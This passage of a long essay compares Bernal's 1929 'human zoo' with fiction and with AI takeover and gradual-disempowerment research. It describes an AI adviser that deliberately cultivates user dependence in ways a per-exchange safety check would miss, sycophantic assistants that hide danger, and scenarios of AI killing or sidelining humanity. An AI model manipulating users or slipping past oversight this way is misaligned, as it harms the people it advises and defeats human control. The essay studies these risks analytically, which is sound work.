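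The Claremont reviewer is less worried than Rubin about how our successors would treat those who remain. He thinks they might treat them as people now treat their parents, with respect and occasional irritation at their old ways. But parents can usually find out what their children are doing, and respect is compatible with confinement. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes a later forecast in which machines treat us as parents, and any surviving humans may live in "zoo-like or reservation settings". The reviewer's other argument, that what is good doesn't change even if our descendants do, is a bigger problem for Bernal. He asks who would now give up freedom, self-direction and self-reflection. If these are goods for the mechanizers, Bernal needs to explain why they aren't goods for everyone else.

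The French philosopher Rémi Brague sets Bernal within the modern project of mastering nature. In *The Kingdom of Man*, he argues that people who try to dominate everything end up treating themselves as one more thing to be made, and so efface themselves. This fairly describes the mechanizers, who remake themselves. The zoo seems worse, because there some people treat others as part of the nature they master.

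Nathaniel Comfort, reviewing Rubin in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks Rubin's remedy of modesty is too vague to guide anyone. He prefers an argument from humility. He argues that every advance in biology reveals how much more there is to understand, so people who tried to direct their own evolution would almost surely do it badly. Bernal had admitted as much about the effects of surgery on the mind, but he thought the risk worth taking. If Comfort is right, old mankind may fare better than the people who alter themselves, provided that its keepers stay sane.

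In his note on the book, Cosma Shalizi expects most of Bernal's "box-men" to go mad or to have badly distorted emotions. The brain evolved together with the body, and anyone who has had a fever or been drunk knows that upsetting one upsets the other. He doesn't think "the dubious privilege of turning your nose into a spectrometer" is worth that. He also calls Bernal's claim that ordinary humans are an evolutionary dead end "balderdash". A man in a cylinder would still have the same brain, and ordinary people could work the same machines, an objection Bernal had raised himself. Shalizi argues that tools are already, in effect, part of the human species, so they can evolve while our bodies stay as they are.

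The point about brains holds for the first mechanized men but not for compound minds, which would join many brains and might well outthink any one person. The point about tools is harder to answer, and it changes what old mankind stands to lose. If unaltered people can use the same instruments, they fall behind because they have lost interest or because somebody keeps the instruments from them, not because of their biology. In the second case, whoever withholds the instruments would be responsible for the backwardness that seems to justify the zoo.

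Dyson admired Bernal more than any of these critics did, but he ended his lecture by disagreeing with him. Bernal had hoped to defeat the devil through socialist organization and applied psychology. Dyson preferred to rely on qualities such as toughness, courage, unselfishness and good humour, which he thought had not changed since the Pilgrims sailed for Massachusetts in 1620. He wanted the species to keep them "intact" for centuries to come. He took these qualities from the history written by William Bradford, the colony's governor, who dealt with quarrels, unpaid bills and frightened passengers. Dyson was thinking mainly of the people who would settle in space, and his advice amounts to saying that they should remain part of old mankind after they leave the Earth.

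But Dyson describes these as the virtues of people under stress, and people on Bernal's Earth face very little stress. They have food and peace, and someone else handles emergencies. After enough generations, the people in the zoo might lose the qualities Dyson most wanted to save, unless their keepers sometimes created a crisis to study them.

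## Whether Bernal was the first to picture a kept humanity

Calling Bernal's zoo a prototype could mean that he had the idea first or that others got it from him. He wasn't the first to imagine people living comfortably under something more powerful than themselves, since Samuel Butler had done so sixty-six years earlier. Several well-known writers and scientists acknowledged a debt to Bernal's book, but they mostly took the space colonies from it. His claim to originality rests on a few details of how the zoo works.

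### Horses, cattle and people with buttons

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He argued that machines were a new kingdom of life and were developing much faster than plants or animals had, with human choice taking the place of natural selection. He thought machines would eventually rule, and that man would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" and would probably live better domesticated than wild.

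Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He also saw that this need might end, since machines might one day reproduce without help. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He remarks in a serious tone that meat-eating has made farm animals happier on balance, and he ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. He says that if people can't manage that, they are already slaves and have accepted it.

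In a preface to *Erewhon* (1872), his satire about an imaginary country, Butler recalls that he wrote this letter before the rest of the novel. In the novel, a local author persuades his fellow citizens to destroy most of their machinery. He warns that comfort will make people give in, because most will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price, and the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride. These people closely resemble Bernal's majority, who gladly leave the food and comfort machine to others.

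An opponent in the novel replies that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. His one serious worry is that the body might wither until a man was only a soul with machinery attached, which is nearly Bernal's mechanized man. So Butler had already imagined both of Bernal's human types, but as rival forecasts for a single human race, and he never put one type in charge of the other.

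H. G. Wells pictured a kept humanity before Bernal, in *The Time Machine* (1895). His traveller goes about 800,000 years into the future and finds the Eloi, small, pretty people who play, eat fruit and do no work. Pale creatures called Morlocks live underground with the machinery. The traveller guesses that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from their workers. He supposes that the rich fenced off the countryside and pushed industry underground, while their longer education and more refined habits made marriage between the classes rarer. He first takes the Eloi for the masters, but later works out that the Morlocks clothe them, probably breed them, and eat them.

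In both Wells and Bernal, the keepers and the kept share human ancestors, though in Wells the keepers descend from the servants. Wells also thought that safety would damage people, and his Eloi became smaller, weaker and less intelligent because nothing threatened them for so long. Bernal never suggests that old mankind would decline.

The Eloi are only partly deceived. They dread the dark, and they become upset when the traveller asks about the wells that lead down to the Morlocks, as if he had been rude. Bernal assumed that a zoo's managers would have to be very clever to keep its purpose hidden. The Eloi suggest that the inhabitants might do much of the hiding themselves by agreeing not to talk about it.

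In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), nobody is in charge. People live underground in identical rooms, where they get food, music and conversation by pressing buttons. Their ancestors built the Machine that provides these, but nobody alive understands more than part of it. A Central Committee announces changes but doesn't really decide on them. When it abolishes the respirators people need to visit the surface, only a few lecturers complain, and they soon find they can compile good lectures on the sea from earlier ones.

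Life in the Machine is gentle for those suited to it. Its officials kill babies who look too strong, because they believe an athlete could never be happy there. A young man named Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft, and the repair apparatus drags him back. He tells his mother that the Machine would let everyone die if it could work without them.

Then the music develops a fault, the bath water begins to smell, and one night the beds fail to appear. One committee forwards the complaints to another. People get used to most of the faults, until the system breaks down and kills them. Bernal never explained who would run the food and comfort machine once the scientists had left, and Forster's story is a convincing account of what might happen if nobody did.

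### Property

Zoos had exhibited people long before Bernal wrote. From the 1870s, European and American showmen displayed men, women and children from colonized countries, sometimes beside the animals. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo put Ota Benga, a young man from the Congo, in its monkey house. David Garnett turned the idea into comedy in *A Man in the Zoo* (1924), whose hero quarrels with the woman he loves and volunteers to live in a cage at the London Zoo. All of these people knew they were on display, whereas the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo would not.

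Charles Fort, an American who collected reports of unexplained events, suggested in *The Book of the Damned* (1919) that humanity might be in captivity without knowing it. "I think we're property," he wrote. He proposed that beings from other worlds once fought over the Earth, and that one of them now owns it and warns the others away. He thought the owners don't talk to us for the same reason that farmers don't negotiate with hens. He also thought a few people might know about the owners and steer everyone else, like the sheep that leads a flock. It is unclear how seriously Fort meant any of this, but he published the idea of unwitting captivity ten years before Bernal did.

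The astronomer John Ball gave the idea a scientific form in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He proposed that if intelligent life is common, we have not met any aliens because they have set our region aside as a zoo or wilderness area. According to IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, he reasoned that only the most advanced civilizations matter, since they would destroy, tame or absorb most of the others. People on Earth already leave some land to nature and some remote peoples uncontacted. Ball wrote that the animals in a perfect zoo would not interact with their keepers or know about them.

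Ball predicted that we will never find these aliens, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes this prediction as part of the hypothesis. It makes the hypothesis almost impossible to test, since we would also see an empty sky if there were no aliens. Bernal's old mankind would have the same difficulty testing whether it was in a zoo.

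HowStuffWorks' *The Zoo Hypothesis* describes a more sinister version, also proposed by Ball, in which the aliens stay silent because we are part of an experiment. Bernal's phrase "observation and experiment" covers both versions. Explaining Science's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (2017) notes that the idea was decades old when Ball named it, and the writings of Fort and Bernal support this.

Ball's aliens could keep the secret much more easily than Bernal's mechanizers could. The aliens only have to stay out of sight, since nobody has ever met them. The mechanizers would leave the Earth in front of everyone, so later generations would have to forget what happened or believe a false account of it.

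### The Great Brains

The story most like Bernal's came out a year after his book, in Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows a long succession of human species. The third species grows a gigantic human brain and houses it in a building full of pumps and gauges. The brain has clever hands, immense curiosity and almost no other instincts.

This Great Brain comes to power much as Bernal expected his scientists to. It begins to enjoy suggesting solutions to social problems, people ask for its advice more and more, and it eventually becomes an autocrat. It feels nothing for its subjects, but it has worked out their psychology accurately and manages them as a good trainer manages animals. After about three thousand years it has some ten thousand more brains built, and these become the fourth human species. The Third Men farm and manufacture for the brains, knowing whom they serve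 and at first proud to do it.

The Brains' research eventually stalls. They decide to multiply their number a thousandfold, and tell the Third Men to expect more work and less pleasure. They also order the slaughter of all useless animals, which the Third Men regard as sacred. The farmers stop sending food, and some of the Brains starve. Bernal's scientists would have to fear the same kind of strike for as long as they needed other people's labour. The Brains win with an army of specially bred humans whose wills they control from a distance. They then exterminate the other Third Men, except for a few they cage for experiments.

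For thousands of years the Brains torture these captives in the hope of learning how to improve their own minds. They learn almost nothing about brain tissue, but they gradually see that the captives value love, art and the use of their bodies as firmly as the Brains value knowledge. They conclude that they are the defective ones, because they have hardly any body. So they design a fifth species with complete bodies to replace themselves.

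Stapledon's Brains never leave the Earth, and the result supports Bernal's guess that two human types would fight if they had to share a planet. In other ways the story is a fairly damaging reply to Bernal, whether or not Stapledon meant it as one. His Brains lack the reverence that Bernal's keepers have alongside their curiosity, and curiosity alone makes them cruel and then leaves them stuck.

### Pets, pensioners and corgis

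*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, described Shakey, a wheeled robot in California that could push a ramp up to a platform and roll up it. Darrach saw the robot as a sign of much greater things to come. He quoted Marvin Minsky, who helped found artificial intelligence as a field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Others in the field thought it would take fifteen years. Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him.

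Minsky's remark about pets comes at the end of an argument about dependence. Experts Darrach consulted expected economic planners, military commanders and diplomats to hand more and more decisions to computers. Minsky said that switching off a system that ran the economy would be like cutting off its food supply, and would leave America at the mercy of the Russians. He said that once the computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

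Butler's domesticated humans have a job to do, which gives their owners a reason to look after them. Minsky's have none, so they depend on the owners' liking to have them around. (Philosophers disagree about whether a well-treated pet has anything to complain of.)

The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that people could arrange something more secure before the machines took over. In *Robot* (1999) he imagined fully automated companies doing all the work while people lived in comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on the companies. Laws built into the companies would keep them obedient, and much of their expansion would take place in space. People could remake themselves as machines, but they would have to give up their legal status as humans and leave the Earth.

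This is the later picture closest to Bernal's division of the heavens and the Earth. But Moravec's retired humans know what is going on, start with some legal power over their keepers, and can join those who leave. Moravec didn't expect the arrangement to last forever.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark sketched twelve futures, including a "zookeeper" in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans roughly as people keep rare animals. They are safe, but they know they are in a zoo and hate it. Bernal's zoo is more like another of Tegmark's futures, the "protector god", in which the AI cares about human happiness and intervenes so discreetly that people feel in charge of their own lives and many doubt it exists. Its control is hidden, as in Bernal's zoo, but it does not experiment on people.

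One of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, departs further from Bernal and is an odd example of a kept humanity, because the actual humans are dead. AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons and scan many of the victims' brains for later study. They also make human-like creatures that differ from us about as much as corgis do from wolves. These creatures sit in something like an office all day, watching reports of what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approving of it. The AI keeps them because their approval satisfies some of its drives.

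| Picture | Who are the keepers? | Human in origin? | Do the kept know? | Why keep them? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863, 1872) | Machines | No, but people build them | Yes, and most accept it | The machines need their labour | Only by destroying the machines |
| Wells (1895) | Morlocks | Yes | Partly, but they avoid the subject | Food | Apparently not |
| *The Machine Stops* (1909) | A machine that nobody directs | No, but people built it | Yes | It runs as its builders left it, and needs attendants | With a permit at first, later only to die |
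| Fort (1919) | Beings from another world | No | A few might | Fort never settles this | Unclear |
| Bernal (1929) | Mechanized men and compound minds | Yes | No | Observation and experiment | Bernal mentions no way out |
| Stapledon (1930) | Great Brains | Yes | Yes | Labour, then experiments | No |
| Minsky, in Darrach (1970) | Computers | No, but people built them | Unclear | The computers might like having them | Unclear |
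| Ball's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) | Aliens | No | No | To leave them undisturbed, or to study them | Unclear |
| Moravec (1999) | Automated companies | No, but people designed them | Yes | Laws that people made | Yes, by giving up being human |
| Tegmark's zookeeper (2017) | One AI | No, but people built its predecessors | Yes, and they hate it | Much as people keep rare animals | No |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | AI systems | No, but people built their predecessors | Unclear | Their approval satisfies the AI | Apparently not |

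### What was new

The idea of humans living in comfort under superior beings was already old by 1929. So was the idea of a divided human species, which Wells had used in 1895 and Haldane in *The Last Judgment* in 1927. Fort had also imagined humans as unwitting captives before Bernal did.

Bernal seems to have been the first to imagine keeping a whole human population for research. He also seems to have been the first to move the keepers into space and leave the others on Earth, since Fort's owners were never from Earth. Wells's Morlocks descend from people, but the first of Bernal's keepers would have been ordinary people themselves, and would remember the life they were studying. No one else in the table has keepers like that, except perhaps Moravec, whose former humans leave the Earth but don't run it.

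A forgotten magazine story from the 1920s could overturn any of these priority claims. The claim about the combination is probably safer, because the parts fit together so awkwardly that few people would have thought of combining them by chance. Keepers who grew up on Earth have the most reason to care about the people there and would find it hardest to justify experimenting on them.

The later AI scenarios mostly drop this combination. Their keepers are machines that people built, with no childhood on Earth, and people usually know that the machines are in control. On these points the scenarios are closer to Butler than to Bernal, and Butler's 1863 letter is probably their prototype, if any single text is.

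### Who took what from Bernal

In the preface to his later novel *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon credits Bernal's book with the idea of artificial planets. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, dated July 1930, he thanks three Liverpool professors for scientific advice but doesn't mention Bernal. He could easily have read Bernal by then. The likeness between the Great Brains and Bernal's scientists doesn't prove that he had, because both men had read Wells and experiments on keeping animal heads and brains alive were in the news.

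Bernal influenced Freeman Dyson partly through Stapledon. Dyson said he got the idea of the Dyson sphere from *Star Maker*, and he praised Bernal directly in his 1972 lecture. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill and his colleagues designed a round space colony for about ten thousand people and called it a Bernal sphere, in honour of Bernal's chapter on the world. O'Neill hoped that ordinary people with ordinary bodies would live in such colonies, and he did not intend them as a human zoo.

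Arthur C. Clarke called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made, and some of his fiction resembles its last chapters. In *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords give humanity peace and plenty, forbid it to travel to the stars, and hide what they are preparing it for. People grow happy and rather dull, and pursue science with less drive. But Clarke said no book had influenced him more than *Last and First Men*, and the Overlords were never human and are not free, since they serve a greater mind.

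Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has a closer parallel. Its aliens began as flesh, moved their brains and then their thoughts into machines, and finally became beings of radiation, almost exactly the order in Bernal. At the end of the novel, they put an astronaut in a comfortable suite copied from human television. Stanley Kubrick, who made the film with Clarke, described the room in an interview as a human zoo. He may have got the phrase from Bernal by way of Clarke, but by then it was also the title of a popular book by the zoologist Desmond Morris, who used it to describe modern cities.

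## How closely the picture matches gradual disempowerment by AI

In Bernal's forecast, scientists begin as advisers and everyone else gets used to letting them run things, without anyone seizing power. Most writing about the dangers of AI deals with sudden takeovers, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a change much more like Bernal's. They argue that AI could replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government, and that people would lose their influence as they lost their roles. They would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, even if no machine had ever turned against anyone.

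### Why institutions have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states work tolerably well for people. The first is that people control these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a belief needs people to pass it on. Leaders who neglect those people for long damage their own institutions, so even selfish leaders have to look after them to some extent. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

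AI could end this dependence, and deliberate control, such as voting, would probably weaken too. A government that ignores an election today needs officials to carry out its orders and police to clear the streets, and some of them may refuse. If machines did both jobs, voters would find it much harder to make the government accept the result.

Most people live on wages and spend them on what they want, so firms compete to supply it. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps employing people loses business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of all income, and people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but control only a tiny share of the world's resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't count on getting what they need.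 Relative disempowerment can amount to benign disempowerment, a future in which humans are safe and comfortable but have no real say over what happens.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, people have both made culture and passed it on. An ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them, which limited how far the most harmful ideas spread. AI systems can now write stories and carry on much of the conversation, so an idea could spread widely even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

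States have needed people's taxes, their labour in offices and their willingness to fight. If AI supplied the money and the staff, a state could keep growing stronger while its citizens mattered less to it. Kulveit and colleagues write that politicians might still "ostensibly make the decisions" but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. They compare people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm", although farmers want something from their cattle and such a state might want nothing from its citizens.

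### How one loss leads to another

People often use one of these systems to correct another. If wages fall, for example, voters can demand that the state tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only moves the burden to another system. People who live on benefits depend completely on the state, which needs them less than ever. Companies that have grown rich without workers can also spend the money on lobbying and persuading the public, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people.

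*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media recommendation algorithms, which it says have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. The evidence on social media doesn't support so strong a claim, and wages seem just as likely a starting point. But the order may not matter much if losing influence in one area makes losing it in others more likely.

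Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a hostile AI. A firm might automate its accounts to save money, and a ministry might use AI because a rival ministry does. Both decisions are sensible, and neither seems to be about who will run the world. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which people handed over personal judgments to Claude. This could contribute to the same process if teams of AI systems and deferential humans outcompete people who think for themselves.

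### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make the economic part of the argument more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether those in charge stay there. AI that can do nearly all work removes the first reason and weakens the second. They expect companies to stop hiring juniors and then automate upwards through the ranks, leaving only the top executives and sometimes replacing them too.

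Drago and Laine draw their evidence from rentier states, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil. These states gain little by educating their citizens, and many neglect them badly. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they need at least a few workers to extract it. AI keeps improving and could eventually replace those workers too. Ordinary people would then depend at best on "benevolent charity".

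Oil states differ widely in how well they provide for their people, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per head from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) conclude that some oil states are generous because their rulers face serious subversion and use welfare to win the population over. They base this on a case study of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s and a statistical comparison of countries around the world.

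This is the best evidence on how rulers treat people whose work they don't need, and it only partly supports Drago and Laine. It shows people can live well on income they did nothing to produce. But Omanis got their hospitals because they could threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that threat, and they point out that a regime that buys off its people can always go back to repression.

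Norway did better without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. They want people to build AI that makes human workers more useful, because they don't trust good institutions to last once the incentives have gone. This would buy time, but if AI really does become better than people at everything, no tool can keep people useful for long. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes instead to tax the use of AI early, while governments still have reasons to care. (It also says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with the Omani figures.)

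### Who would actually lose

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that all income would then go to the small fraction of people who own capital, unless AI systems own property themselves. He therefore expects a few people to hold most of the power. He can't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be sidelined, since there are few enough of them to strike a deal and they could ask a truthful AI where events were heading. He thinks a future in which every human loses power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

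Defenders of the argument answer that owning something is different from directing it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, and someone who has lost a fortune can't fall back on wages if there are none. The royal example doesn't fit gradual disempowerment very well, because one British king was executed and another deposed before later monarchs gave up power peacefully.

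Davidson also tries to build the most plausible version of the view he is criticizing, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies supply those. Truthful advice is still available, but few people ask for it. People who insist on accurate warnings become a shrinking minority, partly because they are less keen to found AI companies.

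He seems right that the case that most people will lose power is much stronger than the case that everyone will. The claim about most people is also closer to Bernal's picture, in which the majority loses its influence to other humans.

Davidson also thinks that a slow problem leaves time to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) casts doubt on this, arguing that governments attend to whatever is visibly collapsing and keep paying for emergency relief while the slower loss of human influence continues. Elections still take place, and representatives ratify what the algorithms recommend. But a slow loss isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons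 to expect people to lose their influence, but permanence requires something more, such as a security force that no longer needs human members.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats people as onlookers. In its feedback loops, he says, every loss causes further losses and nobody pushes back. But people have pushed back before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. AI now also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than those textile workers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so what happens in one needn't happen everywhere.

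This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it does less damage to the claim about incentives. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and the Luddites lost even while employers still needed workers. Jedlička's objection suggests that resistance has to come early, and that a country that resisted successfully could show others what they were giving up.

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper. He asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power might be a good thing, as most people now think the decline of the aristocracy was. But aristocrats who ran out of money could get jobs because employers still needed human beings, and people who lose power to AI might not have that option.

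### Advice, labour and timing

Bernal left unexplained why a government would take advice it disliked, and the AI literature has better answers than he did. One is competition. A minister who rejects good advice may see a rival country or party accept it and pull ahead. Another is habit, which Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has modelled mathematically. He considers an AI that can only talk, and lets ε stand for the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. After each round, the share becomes:

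(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ how quickly reliance fades. As an invented example, suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. Someone who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it about 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds and eventually levels off at about 83 per cent, while remaining free to refuse at every step.

Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded with the user's approval would benefit from deliberately building reliance. This depends on how long the relationship lasts. In his worked example, the adviser does best by simply answering if the session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating dependence if it lasts sixteen. A safety check that looks at one exchange at a time would miss this. The model leaves out people who learn from advice and make a better plan of their own, so it probably exaggerates the loss. But it supports Bernal's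 guess that advisory bodies could end up with real sovereignty, since governments keep their advisers for much longer than sixteen rounds.

The second match is closer than Bernal could have known. He never found a convincing reason why scientists would stop needing labour and gifted recruits from outside, but AI would provide one. Machines that can do routine laboratory work would replace the labourers, and machines that can do first-class research would replace both the recruits and the scientists themselves. Bernal's ruling class stays in charge because nobody else can do its work, so such machines would soon put it in the same position as the people it had left behind.

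In both accounts, people also notice the change too late. Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent this by tracking the change, for example by measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. Bernal addresses Jedlička's point better than they do, since he gives a whole chapter to the people who would hate mechanization and thinks they might win.

### Rulers with purposes

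The largest difference in mechanism is that Bernal's world has rulers who keep the masses docile on purpose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the result can come about without anyone wanting it. If people end up contented and harmless, it may be because contented people buy more, or because stories that keep people quiet spread faster than others.

For the people who lose power, being ruled by a small group of scientists has some advantages over being displaced by competition between companies. The scientists can feel guilty, quarrel or change their minds, and their subjects can at least know whom to petition. With competition, there is no one whose conscience they can appeal to. On the other hand, rulers can look for resistance and stop it, while an undirected process may leave people some decisions to make for themselves. Davidson's version, in which a few powerful owners have a great many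 AI systems working for them, would combine the rulers' purposes with the machines' efficiency.

Bernal also assumes that the machinery providing food and comfort keeps running after the scientists have lost interest in Earth, and he never asks why anyone would go on paying for it. Kulveit and colleagues ask this question, as do Drago and Laine. If people have been comfortable largely because others needed them, their comfort becomes insecure when the need ends.

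### The price of upkeep

The need for labour and recruits holds Bernal's scientists back, but it also gives them a selfish reason to feed, house and educate everybody. Bernal expects both needs to weaken, and he considers only how this would free the scientists. It would also remove their practical reason for looking after old mankind, leaving only reverence and research as reasons to do so.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that maintaining one person costs the keepers 10 units a year, and that the person's work contributes 40 units at first but half as much every ten years. The keepers' income starts at 100 units for each person they maintain and doubles every ten years. In one version, the cost of upkeep never changes. In the other, half of it is for land and energy that the keepers could use themselves, and the price of that half rises as fast as their income.

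| Year | Person contributes | Steady upkeep | Gain or loss | Upkeep with dearer land | Gain or loss | Keepers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | +30 | 10 | +30 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 15 | +5 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 | −15 | 400 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 45 | −40 | 800 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 10 | −7.5 | 85 | −82.5 | 1,600 |

With steady prices, the person pays for themselves until year 20 and costs the keepers money afterwards. Daily life needn't change that year, so nobody on Earth would notice that their comfort now depended on the keepers' goodwill. But by year 40 this goodwill costs the keepers less than half of one per cent of their income, and the share keeps falling.

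If land and energy become more expensive, the person becomes a burden before year 20, and the burden levels off at about a twentieth of everything the keepers have. Keepers who feel only slight affection for people might not give up that much. Food and entertainment would be easy to provide, but a whole planet to enjoy them on might not be. The dispute over sunlight is about the same problem.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how productive AI must be before the public could share widely in the income from it, given running costs and how much of that income a government can capture. The paper also notes that a market dominated by a few firms may offer more income to capture but leave everyone else more dependent on those firms. Being able to afford to share this income doesn't give a government a reason to do so. Equatorial Guinea, for example, could have afforded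 clinics but didn't fund them.

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. His *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants zinc that they own. If people can punish theft, it trades. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival superintelligence, it takes less so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence still leaves them enough to stay productive, like a king who wants to collect taxes again next year. Even one with no lasting interest in them may have to pay in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet and people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive.

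These are good reasons to think that power and indifference aren't enough for disaster, but they all assume that people make something the superintelligence wants and can't get more cheaply without them. In the table, Thompson's argument holds for the first twenty years, or for less time if land becomes more expensive. After that, people couldn't protect themselves by threatening to stop working, because the keepers would save money if they stopped.

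People could still matter by being dangerous, as Omanis did. A keeper who fears revolt may spend 10 units on someone who contributes 2.5 if unrest would cost more than the difference. Bernal's better organized beings respond to the same danger by reducing the others' numbers. A keeper's choice between hospitals and a cull depends on which costs less, and Omanis were fortunate that their sultan chose hospitals on that basis.

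Families constantly look after people who aren't useful, and most rich countries support people who will never work. The British monarchy is the example closest to Bernal's, since Parliament took away its power over several centuries but still pays for its palaces, largely out of something like curious reverence. But these arrangements exist among people who can imagine changing places. Taxpayers expect to grow old, and pensioners can vote. A royal family is also very small, and supporting nine-tenths of mankind would cost much more.

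Reverence also has to last. A keeper who needs workers every day will look after them even if it feels nothing for them. Reverence has to pass from one generation to the next or, in Bernal's case, survive centuries of change within the same mind. If it had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, and the old mankind would have no means of restoring it once it had gone.

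That leaves research, the only use Bernal gives people after the split. It might protect some of them, but if an experiment needed only a million people, it would give no reason to feed the rest of a population of two billion.

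## Whether a comfortable life without power is a loss

Suppose the doubts about upkeep are wrong, so that the food never runs out, the keepers never lose their reverence, and old mankind goes on dancing, painting and going to church for a million years. It is hard to say what would be wrong with this. People who dislike the idea usually have several complaints at once, about power, lies, experiments and wasted promise, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

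### A kind master is still a master

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) addresses the complaint about power. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, starts from Minsky's remark about computers keeping us as pets. Most people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks that even complete success would be a disaster, because humans would still be pets, however kindly they were treated.

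He takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism. (The name refers to the Roman republic, not to any present-day party.) Roman writers held that a slave whose master let him do as he pleased was a slave all the same, since the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

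1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. So if citizens control how the state makes its laws, a tax is not arbitrary just because somebody hates paying it.

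Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this with two older views. For Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want, so a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this conclusion by requiring every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close those options at will. On Pettit's view, old mankind could be content and still be unfree, like the prisoner who has learned to like prison.

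Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid being a master. An AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Sparrow sees some merit in an AI that consults us first and carries out our wishes, but he says that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that we must be able to stop the AI when its reasons don't convince us. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence mostly assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI.

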